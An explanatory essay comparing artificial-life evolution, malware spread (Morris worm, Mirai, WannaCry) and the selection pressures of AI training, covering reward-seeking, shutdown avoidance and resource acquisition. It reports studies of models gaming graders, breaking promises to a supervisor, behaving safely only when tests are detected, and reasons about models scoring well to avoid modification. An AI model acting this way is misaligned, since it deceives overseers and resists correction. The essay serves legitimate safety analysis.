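All these programs are tiny, and a simulator supplies everything they need. They never have to pay for a server, steal a password or get past someone trying to delete them. Ray kept Tierra closed because he feared that programs evolving on real computers could become viruses hard to eradicate.

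Evolution in these worlds also tends to stall. In Ray's longest runs, programs stayed about 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then grew to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million, and Ray did not see them settle at a substantially larger size. Two populations died out soon after their programs grew longer still. Ray suspected copying errors, since longer programs have more errors per copy. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 80 instructions averages 0.08 errors per copy, and a program of 1,000 averages one.

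A simulated world can also stall when too few of its inhabitants die. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes a run in which self-copying patterns filled their grid, few cells died afterwards, and the system settled into stable colonies. Ray had added the reaper to prevent this. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without it "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born".

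When Cicala and colleagues gave the entire population of Z80 programs a single polynomial in each run, the programs solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers. Populations with all 32 tasks did much better when 5% of pairings drew partners from the whole population, because programs that could do an easy task provided starting points for harder ones. The 32-byte limit still restricted what the programs could calculate.

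Ray doubted that worms and viruses would evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. The Z80 experiments weaken that argument, because self-copying programs evolved in a real processor's instruction set, though only inside a simulator that tolerates errors. Language models weaken it further, because GPT-4.1 mini uses a manual and the existing code when it modifies a warrior, and far fewer of the resulting programs fail to run.

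## How malware spreads and changes

Malware is software that people write to damage or misuse other people's computers. Much of it copies itself, as Ray's programs did, but it runs on real machines whose owners try to delete it. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford distinguishes worms, which run on their own, from viruses, which add themselves to other programs and run only when those programs do.

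A programmer writes malware's tendency to spread into its code, and the environment then determines which programs last. New variants come from authors, from people who obtain an author's code, and from tools that disguise a program automatically. Patches, antivirus software, rival malware and arrests remove variants.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. The worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 of them at its height, according to estimates Spafford gives.

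Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked each computer for an existing copy. Morris feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report one. He therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy.

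He underestimated how often the worm would check machines for an existing copy. Each copy ran until someone shut down its computer, typically every week or two. Once most of the vulnerable machines were infected, nearly every check found a copy already there. A copy that checked k machines during its lifetime then left about k/7 new copies, so the number of copies kept growing as long as k was above 7. With k = 70, each copy would leave ten more. Machines filled up with copies and crashed.

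Every copy of the Morris worm followed the same rules, so natural selection played no part in its spread. The worm went far beyond what its author intended because he misjudged one number. The lack of variation made it easier to stop. Within about a day, programmers at Berkeley had posted patches for all the flaws it used, and no variant existed that could get around them.

### Mirai and its forks

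Mirai infected home routers, cameras and video recorders and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an operator controls remotely. Its operators used the botnet to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracked the botnet's size by counting the infected devices that were searching for new victims at the start of each hour.

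| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 (peak) |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

In Mirai's first two months, its developers gave it more passwords to try and made it shut down rival malware on the devices it entered. On 30 September 2016, its source code appeared on a public forum, and anyone could now make their own version, or fork. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many competing operators. Forks removed each other from devices, and some operators attacked each other directly. Of the 484 control-server addresses in the study, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

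The release clearly increased the number of variants, but its effect on the number of infected devices is less certain. SecurityWeek reports that the company Level 3 found infections more than doubled after the release, to nearly 500,000. The hourly counts show no such jump until late November, when a fork began to exploit a flaw in another group of home routers. Infections then fell, probably because the telephone company Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. In February 2017 police arrested a suspect in the attack on those routers.

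Other network operators seem to have acted too. Telefónica Colombia had 38,589 fewer infected devices in February than in September, a fall of 98.5%. Restarting a device also erased Mirai, so the botnet had to keep reinfecting devices to maintain its size.

New features did not guarantee success. One fork rapidly added new passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 groups in traffic to its control servers, a rough measure of size. The group with the most traffic showed no sign of changing. Still, people kept modifying Mirai, and *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) drew on more than 32,000 samples.

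### Emotet's return

On 27 January 2021, authorities in eight countries announced that they had taken control of the servers behind the Emotet botnet. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) called it one of the most significant botnets of the past decade. Emotet used several hundred servers, and Ukrainian police identified two people who had helped run it, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Within a year it was spreading again, according to *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay on AI agents that copy themselves.

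Someone who still wants to run a piece of malware can restart it from a saved file even after every running copy is gone, whereas a population of bacteria cannot come back once every cell has died. Emotet's return therefore shows that people had kept the code, or could rebuild it, and had a reason to use it, but it is only weak evidence that the program itself was good at surviving.

### New disguises and new abilities

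Antivirus programs often recognise malware by characteristic patterns in the file. Malware authors respond by packing the program, which means re-encoding it so that the file looks different but does the same thing when it runs. Software can do this automatically thousands of times. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) call the result cryptic variation, in contrast to functional variation, which changes what the program does.

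Most of the apparent variety in malware is superficial. In *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017) unpacked 7,793 files from ten malware families and treated files with the same set of functions as one version. On average, there were 26 times fewer versions than files. In the Sytro family, 1,354 files were six versions.

Selection can favour some cryptic variants over others, since a file that a scanner misses will outlast one that it catches. Iliopoulos and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that these variants all reproduce equally well and that selection cannot act on them. But the advantage of a good disguise rarely accumulates, because a copy that gets a fresh disguise does not inherit the one that worked for its parent. An antivirus program that watches behaviour can also catch all the disguised copies at once.

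Changes in how malware functions can be traced in a family tree. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) built one from 103,883 samples in 538 families, based on how similar their code and behaviour were. To test it, they compared the order of closely related samples in the tree with the order in which people first submitted them to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The two orders agreed for 87% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random ordering. Some families changed more than ten times as fast as others.

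Shared functions are better at showing that two programs are related than at showing which came first. Mirai has 37 named functions for attacking, scanning and shutting down rivals. MooBot, a later botnet, has 14 of them, including all of Mirai's attack code, and adds new attacks, so it is a fork. Bashlite, an older botnet, shares only scanning and rival-killing functions, because Mirai's authors had borrowed from it. Yet the family tree built from shared functions makes Bashlite a descendant of Mirai, which reverses the documented history. A tree also cannot show a program with two parents, although malware authors often combine code from several sources.

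People still make most of these changes. *Tracking the IoT botnet's bloodline*, a 2025 paper, reports that botnets of household devices are hard to analyse because code reuse is widespread and attackers make small edits to avoid detection.

### Why random errors rarely produce better malware

Machine code is a string of numbers that a processor reads as instructions, values and addresses. Changing one bit can turn one instruction into another or send the processor to the wrong place in memory. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, only a fraction of a percent of mutations to ordinary PC machine code are harmless, compared with several percent to tens of percent in the languages used in artificial-life experiments. They say new abilities evolve best when between 10% and 40% of mutations are harmless.

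Software is less fragile when the changes come in larger pieces. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped whole statements or instructions in 22 programs. On average, programs still passed all their tests after 36.8% of the changes. These changes keep each instruction intact, which probably explains much of why they break programs less often than flipping bits does.

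Several changes in a row are still risky. If each change has the same independent chance of being harmless, about 5% of programs would survive three random changes at Schulte's rate. If only 0.5% of changes were harmless, about one in eight million would. A program that still works has not necessarily improved. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug. Useful changes can arise by chance, but finding one may take thousands of attempts.

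Accidents have occasionally produced malware that survived. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a damaged copy of the CIH virus that most scanners missed because the damage had changed a part the virus did not need for copying. An error in Microsoft Word also created thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are written in the scripting language of office documents. Many kept working because they skipped over errors and needed only one copying command to spread.

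WannaCry, a worm released in 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. The original stopped spreading if it could connect to a particular web address, known as its kill switch. SecurityBrief Asia's *From predator to high-risk vaccine* reports that researchers at the security company Sophos had found 12,480 variants by 2019. All 2,725 variants they analysed bypassed the kill switch, and none of these could encrypt files. According to Sophos, ten variants made up 66.7% of all detections. The company detected the intact original only 40 times.

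A variant that stops at the kill switch leaves few copies, while one that can no longer encrypt files can still spread, and its victims have less reason to notice it. The worm that couldn't encrypt kept copying itself even though it brought in no ransom. It also protected some computers, because a machine that already had it was immune to the harmful version.

The origin of the variants is less clear. A Sophos researcher suggested to SearchSecurity that incomplete transfers between computers had damaged the worm, but said his team had not seen this happen. A person may have written the bypass. If errors did produce the broken copies, selection preserved the worm's ability to spread but not the purpose that spreading had served. Even then, the errors only removed an ability, since a programmer had written the code for spreading.

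### Malware and Lewontin's conditions

Malware easily meets two of Lewontin's three conditions, heredity and differential reproduction. Heredity is strong because computers normally copy files exactly. The WannaCry detections show that differential reproduction is strong too, and the variants that do well change over time. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware to the way one plant community replaces another. New kinds of malware took over as computers changed, rivals appeared and antivirus software improved.

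Variation is the condition that malware meets least well. Malware varies enormously in appearance, but its useful new abilities have come almost entirely from people. Selection can still act on variation that people supply, as it did when Mirai's forks competed for devices. This was closer to an ecosystem scenario than to breeding, since no one controlled which forks spread. But malware developers supplied both the tendency to spread and nearly all the improvements to it. If they all stopped work, existing malware could survive on unpatched machines for years, but it would seldom find a way into patched ones.

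### When a language model supplies the changes

A language model can make changes that are much more likely to work than random ones, as GPT-4.1 mini did with the warriors in Core War. Amalan and colleagues note that language models can write new malware that works and evades detection, and that criminals already have models built to do this, such as WormGPT. New versions may appear faster if a criminal uses a model to write them, but a person still decides what to change and release.

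Useful variation would no longer depend on an author if malware called a model while running, had it rewrite the malware's code, and passed the new code on to its copies. All three of Lewontin's conditions could then hold without an author.

Calling a model would not be enough to make malware improve from copy to copy. If the model only gives the same program a new appearance, it does the same job as a packer. If each copy starts again from the original code, improvements cannot build up, however good each rewrite is. Such malware would also need access to a model. A company that sells access could refuse its requests, but could not block malware that used an open-weight model running elsewhere. AI agents whose character is stored in short text files could vary even more easily, because almost any edit leaves a text that a model can follow.

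Iliopoulos and colleagues think evolution might in most cases produce harmless forms of malware, and WannaCry's broken variants fit that expectation.

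## What gradient training selects for

Tierra's programs and Mirai's forks existed as many separate copies, and those that copied faster or lasted longer became more common. Gradient training works on a single network. At each step, it replaces the network's weights θ with

θ − η∇L(θ).

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Each training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

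A network with one weight, w, predicts wx for an input x. If w = 2 and x = 2, it predicts 4, but the correct answer is 6. The squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to w is 2(wx − 6)x = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent raises w by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 2.4. The prediction rises to 4.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a large language model uses the same procedure to adjust billions of weights at once.

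Nothing reproduces in this process. The weight of 2.4 is the old weight with a new value, and no other network with w = 3 was competing to replace it. The network also can't keep its old weight by defending it. If part of a network tended to protect its own weights file, and this made its predictions worse, training would weaken that tendency. If the tendency had no effect on the predictions, its gradient would be zero, and training would neither remove it nor spread it.

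### The argument against a survival drive

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American that people expect intelligent machines to seek dominance because intelligence and the survival instinct evolved together in our ancestors. They said AI systems never had to evolve, so they have no reason to share that instinct. Drexler made a longer version of the argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which he revised two months later as *The Resource Frame*. He writes that evolution selected whole organisms, while machine learning selects weights, network designs, training methods and datasets for how well they perform tasks. A system's persistence isn't in the training objective, so he expects no built-in drive to persist or to acquire resources.

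Drexler is right about pretraining, because developers assemble the text beforehand and the network's predictions don't change which text it trains on next. But in reinforcement learning, the model's own actions produce the examples it learns from, so its behaviour can affect how training changes it.

The step from the objective to the result is weaker, because training can produce a tendency that no one wrote into the objective, provided the tendency helps to earn reward. Hunger isn't an objective of natural selection either, but it spread because animals that felt hunger left more young. If an agent earns reward for keeping a website online, and the website goes down whenever the agent does, then habits that keep the agent running will lead to more reward.

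Drexler accepts much of this. He uses the term "contingent agency" for goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning, imitation of people, design choices or the pursuit of profit. He thinks developers and governments can address such behaviour by changing the conditions that cause it, and that a foundational drive would be harder to counter. His claim is therefore narrower than the original title suggests. In the revised essay, he states outright that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways.

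He also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs don't. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is inevitable. But one safe design can't settle his claim that survival drives don't emerge "by default", because that claim is about what ordinary training produces.

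His best point is that a system trained to win a game "isn't trained to 'want' to play frequently ...". Winning doesn't normally get the system extra games, whereas a beetle that forages well has more descendants.

### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does. Imagine an agent that fixes software in one of three ways. In 90% of its attempts it patches the code by hand, which earns a reward of 1.0 on average. In 9% it writes tests first, which earns 1.2. In 1% it rents extra servers and tries many fixes at once, which earns 2.0. A simple rule for updating these shares is

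new share = old share × reward ÷ mean reward.

The mean reward starts at 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 1.028. Renting therefore grows from 1% to 0.01 × 2.0 ÷ 1.028, or 1.9%, after one step.

| Steps | Patching by hand | Testing first | Renting servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| 7 | 36.0% | 12.9% | 51.1% |
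| 10 | 7.7% | 4.8% | 87.5% |

After seven steps, the behaviour that was rarest at the start accounts for about half of all attempts. The share of attempts that test first grows until the mean reward passes 1.2 and then shrinks, although the reward for testing first never changes.

With very small steps, this rule becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

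dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Here pᵢ is the share of behaviour i, rᵢ is its reward (its fitness, in biology) and r̄ is the mean reward. The natural policy gradient, a kind of reinforcement learning, exactly follows this equation when the set of actions is fixed and training is continuous. It measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, whereas ordinary gradient training measures how much the weights change.

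We can see why the two match by giving each action a score sᵢ and making its probability pᵢ proportional to e^(sᵢ). When the scores change, each probability changes at a rate of pᵢ times the difference between its score's rate of change and the average rate. The natural policy gradient changes each score at the rate rᵢ − r̄. These rates average to zero, so each probability changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, credit Raab and colleagues with connecting the two fields in 2022.

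The ordinary policy gradient favours behaviours that are already common. It changes each score at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so a rare action's score changes slowly. In the example, renting would initially grow about 31 times more slowly than under the replicator equation. Testing first would even grow faster than renting in percentage terms, despite its lower reward. A model's habits from pretraining can therefore affect how reinforcement learning changes it. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, discusses this kind of "rich-get-richer" effect.

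A language model is also more complicated than three separate actions, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which an output's probability still changes in proportion to its current probability, but the change also depends on the rewards of other outputs and on how closely training links them. Rewarding one answer can therefore make similar answers more common, even ones the model didn't produce during training.

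Reinforcement learning spreads whatever behaviour earns reward. Suppose 1% of attempts copied the model's weights to another server, which wasted time and earned a reward of only 0.9. The share of such attempts would fall to 0.4% in seven steps, however many copies they left behind, because the update depends only on reward. The same behaviour would have taken over in Tierra, where programs spread by copying themselves.

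### Traits that spread alongside rewarded ones

A tendency can also spread because it often occurs alongside something that earns reward. Soubki and colleagues show that the Price equation describes this. Their population is a set of prompt-answer pairs, and an answer's relative fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If an observer can judge a trait from the text alone, its average level changes by the covariance between that ratio and the trait. The equation's transmission term is zero for such traits, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

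The researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. They then measured how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

When suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. When they had been right 50% of the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. In every condition, the average change was within 0.016 of the value given by the covariance calculation. A model trained without suggestions got 99% of the questions right, so the task was easy to learn.

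An agent could come to gather resources in the same way. If it happened to request extra memory in the attempts that succeeded, training would make the requests more common even if the memory had not helped. Soubki and colleagues did not test this, and their method explains changes between two versions of a model but does not forecast the rest of a training run. Runs under identical conditions also ended differently, so chance matters a good deal.

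One suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the unwanted trait appears. In the software-fixing example, a penalty of 0.5 for renting servers would only slow the spread of that behaviour, because its reward would still be 1.5. The penalty must exceed 0.8 for testing to earn more reward than renting. It also works only when the grader can detect the renting.

### Which motives training favours

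The same behaviour can come from different motives. An agent might write good code because its users want good code, or because it expects the grader, the program that scores its work, to reward it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a way to reason about which motive training will produce. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions (definition quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern can be as simple as a rule for grabbing any trash that appears in the centre of the camera's view.

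According to Mallen and Shlegeris, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected. Its final influence also depends on how likely it was to arise. They compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence. If two patterns always earn the same reward, training favours neither, and their relative influence depends on how likely each was to arise.

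A small difference in reward can make an initially rare pattern dominant. Suppose a pattern that aims at what users want starts with 99% of the influence, and one that aims at the grader's approval starts with 1%. With a perfect grader, both would receive equal reward and the grader-directed pattern would stay at 1%. If the grader makes occasional mistakes, so that the user-directed pattern averages a reward of 0.95 and the grader-directed one averages 1.00, the simple update rule gives the grader-directed pattern about 12% of the influence after 50 steps and 63% after 100.

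Variety in training may matter as much as mistakes in grading. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every coding exercise, while a trick that works in one is useless in another. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model. In the model, even if reasoning about reward is very unlikely at the start, it dominates after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

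In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes, which researchers had mostly discussed qualitatively. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models, and aim to identify the pressures that spread unwanted traits so that developers can deal with the cause.

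Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the reasoning to other motives that would cause a pattern to be selected. It argues that reward-seeking and these alternatives are all plausible because they are simple aims that lead to the behaviour training favours without an extra chain of reasoning. One such aim might be getting chosen for deployment. This would be closer to a survival drive than reward-seeking is, although it would make a model agreeable for as long as people did the choosing.

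### Testing whether models seek reward

A model that wants to help and one that wants a high score behave alike whenever helping earns a high score. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Suppose the first copy, trained to believe that the grader prefers double quotation marks, uses them in 80% of its programs, and the second, trained to believe that users prefer them, uses them in 30%. The 50-percentage-point difference measures how much more the model follows the grader's preference than the users'.

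This design rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents had described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might have inferred that users shared it. The documents also left out examples of AI models following the grader, which a model could have imitated. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognise such statements as a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. As the run progressed, the checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports clear increases on two of the four main coding tests and mixed results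 on the other two.

Another test looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | broke promise in 40% of attempts | broke promise in 24% |
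| Late | broke promise in 87% of attempts | broke promise in 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do this. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Its honesty had come to depend more on what it expected to earn reward.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model, but only from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The method did less well with a model that Højmark's team had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

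The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result is hard to interpret, since they needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed behaviour. It may also be that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. The o3 result is good evidence that training can increase reward-seeking, but it remains weak evidence that this usually happens until someone finds the same increase in another model family.

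Reinforcement learning can also spread tendencies that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training. This supports Drexler's view that developers can shape what a model tends to do. But a model that seeks reward could also do well on such tests, so the scores alone don't show which motive produced them.

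A reward-seeking system tries to expand only under certain conditions. If it expects the grader to penalise waste, it will release its spare servers, at least while it expects someone to check. If it expects reward only for finished tasks, it may take all the servers it can get. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in an extreme case a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process, but they did not test for this or for any kind of resource-gathering.

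### Scoring well to avoid change

Training can preserve whatever produces a high reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that earn more than the group's average reward more likely and those that earn less than it less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, none is above or below average, so training on that question doesn't change the weights.

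Suppose a model has acquired an aim its developers don't want, such as gathering computing power, and can work out that acting on it during training would lower its score. If the model behaves as the grader wants, training has nothing to correct, and the unwanted aim can remain. Højmark and colleagues use the term "instrumental reward-seeking" for pursuing the grader's approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Their measurement can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake, because both lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present.

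This is a limited exception to the rule that nothing in a network survives by protecting itself. The protective behaviour earns no more reward than honest good behaviour, so reward does not favour a model that protects an unwanted aim over one that simply aims to do the task. It also requires a model that already has the unwanted aim, detects that it is in training and correctly predicts how it will be graded. Gradient training can preserve such an aim without having created it, and the aim stays in one network until people copy the weights.

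### Selection by developers

Developers also select among saved checkpoints and training recipes (combinations of data, rewards and settings), and continue with the ones that work best. Both checkpoints and recipes can pass tendencies on to later versions. If a recipe reliably produces reward-seeking, a new model trained from scratch with it will probably seek reward too, even though it inherits no weights.

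Choosing among checkpoints is weak selection compared with a long training run. Picking the best of 32 checkpoints can make a rare trait at most 32 times as likely in the chosen one. In the software example, renting servers earns twice the reward of patching by hand, so five training steps increase its probability relative to patching by the same factor. But developers can select for things the reward never measured, such as running costs or customers' opinions, and they repeat the choice with every new version.

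Developers can only select on the behavior they see. Suppose seven of ten checkpoints use servers sparingly, two hoard them openly and one hoards them only when it detects no test. If developers discard the two open hoarders, the hidden one's share rises from one in ten to one in eight. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which language models learned shortcuts of this kind, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the model's ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

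Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning as well as at the end. For resource-gathering, that would mean recording how many servers each checkpoint uses and how many its tasks require. A developer who counts only finished tasks will keep the checkpoint that rents the most servers if it also finishes the most tasks, and train the next version from it.

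## Resource-seeking as a means to a goal or as imitation of people

An agent that earned reward for renting servers during training may rent too many afterwards. A system with no such training, and no ancestors that reproduced, could also rent servers, either because it works out that they would help it reach its goal or because it imitates behaviour it has read about.

### The argument from usefulness

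A system whose only goal is to forecast the weather can't forecast while it is switched off, and more computers would improve its forecasts. For such reasons, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that systems with harmless goals would still tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, which would make training lineage almost irrelevant.

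The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in 2012. He held that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent can have a use for more servers without trying to acquire them.

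Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An expansionary drive can be much more modest, but his distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do applies to modest drives too.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state the claim about usefulness mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a set of states that an agent moves between by acting. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

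Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or move to a junction, from which it can reach any of three outcomes and stay there. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final outcome matters. If the rewards of all four outcomes, including shutdown, are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of reward functions, and moving to the junction is best for the other three quarters.

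We can also show this by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the other three outcomes are worth 7, 5 and 2, so the agent should choose shutdown. If we swap the 10 with any of the other numbers, the agent should go to the junction instead. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour the junction.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

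POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. E is an average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

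The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the reward for shutdown with the reward at the junction, and the two are equally likely to be higher.

In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, the theorem implies that for most reward functions a long-term optimiser should avoid being caught, since a dead player can't reach any other outcome. This result is about staying in operation, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

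### What the theorem leaves out

Developers choose reward functions deliberately, so they can counteract the incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose they fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9, while the other three rewards still vary evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of the three exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so shutdown is usually the better choice. But if the junction led to 30 outcomes, the chance would be 96%. Developers therefore need a larger reward for shutdown when the agent has more options.

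Trained networks are also rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result doesn't require optimality and also holds for "retargetable" systems, which can be redirected from one outcome to others by changing some setting. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n variants of its own that avoid it, at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. One of the paper's examples is a system with no goals that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of its six settings.

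Turner himself has become sceptical about applying this work to AI. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about making AI safe. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said the post misrepresents reward, which changes a network's weights during training but doesn't necessarily make the network optimise for reward.

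The theorem therefore can't predict how often a trained model will resist shutdown, because nobody knows the distribution of goals that training produces. But it does show that an agent without a survival instinct can still have a reason to stay on if it cares which outcome occurs, because it can reach more outcomes while running than when it is off.

### Goals that give a reason to stop

An agent sorting a list of 1,000 names has little use for a second data centre. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

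Even a task with a clear end can justify expansion if extra resources are free. Suppose an agent is certain to fail at a $100 task without servers, and each server it rents costs $5 and halves its chance of failure. The fourth server adds $6.25 in expected value and the fifth only $3.13, so the agent should stop at four. If servers were free, it would always gain a little by adding another. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Developers can guard against this by charging the agent for what it uses or by telling it what chance of success is good enough.

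In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that current systems have goals in the relevant sense. He argues that an animal's drives persist across situations and serve a single self, while a program's goals are narrow and tied to a context. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He also cites Drexler's point that one AI system may consist of dozens of models that each run briefly, with no lasting entity that unites them.

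This is a good reason to doubt that today's models seek resources between tasks. But to seek resources during a task, an agent only has to choose actions by how much they help with the task, and a group of short-lived models can do that together. Boudry's objection gets weaker as people give agents longer and more open-ended tasks. An agent told to make a company as profitable as possible has a reason to acquire resources for as long as it runs.

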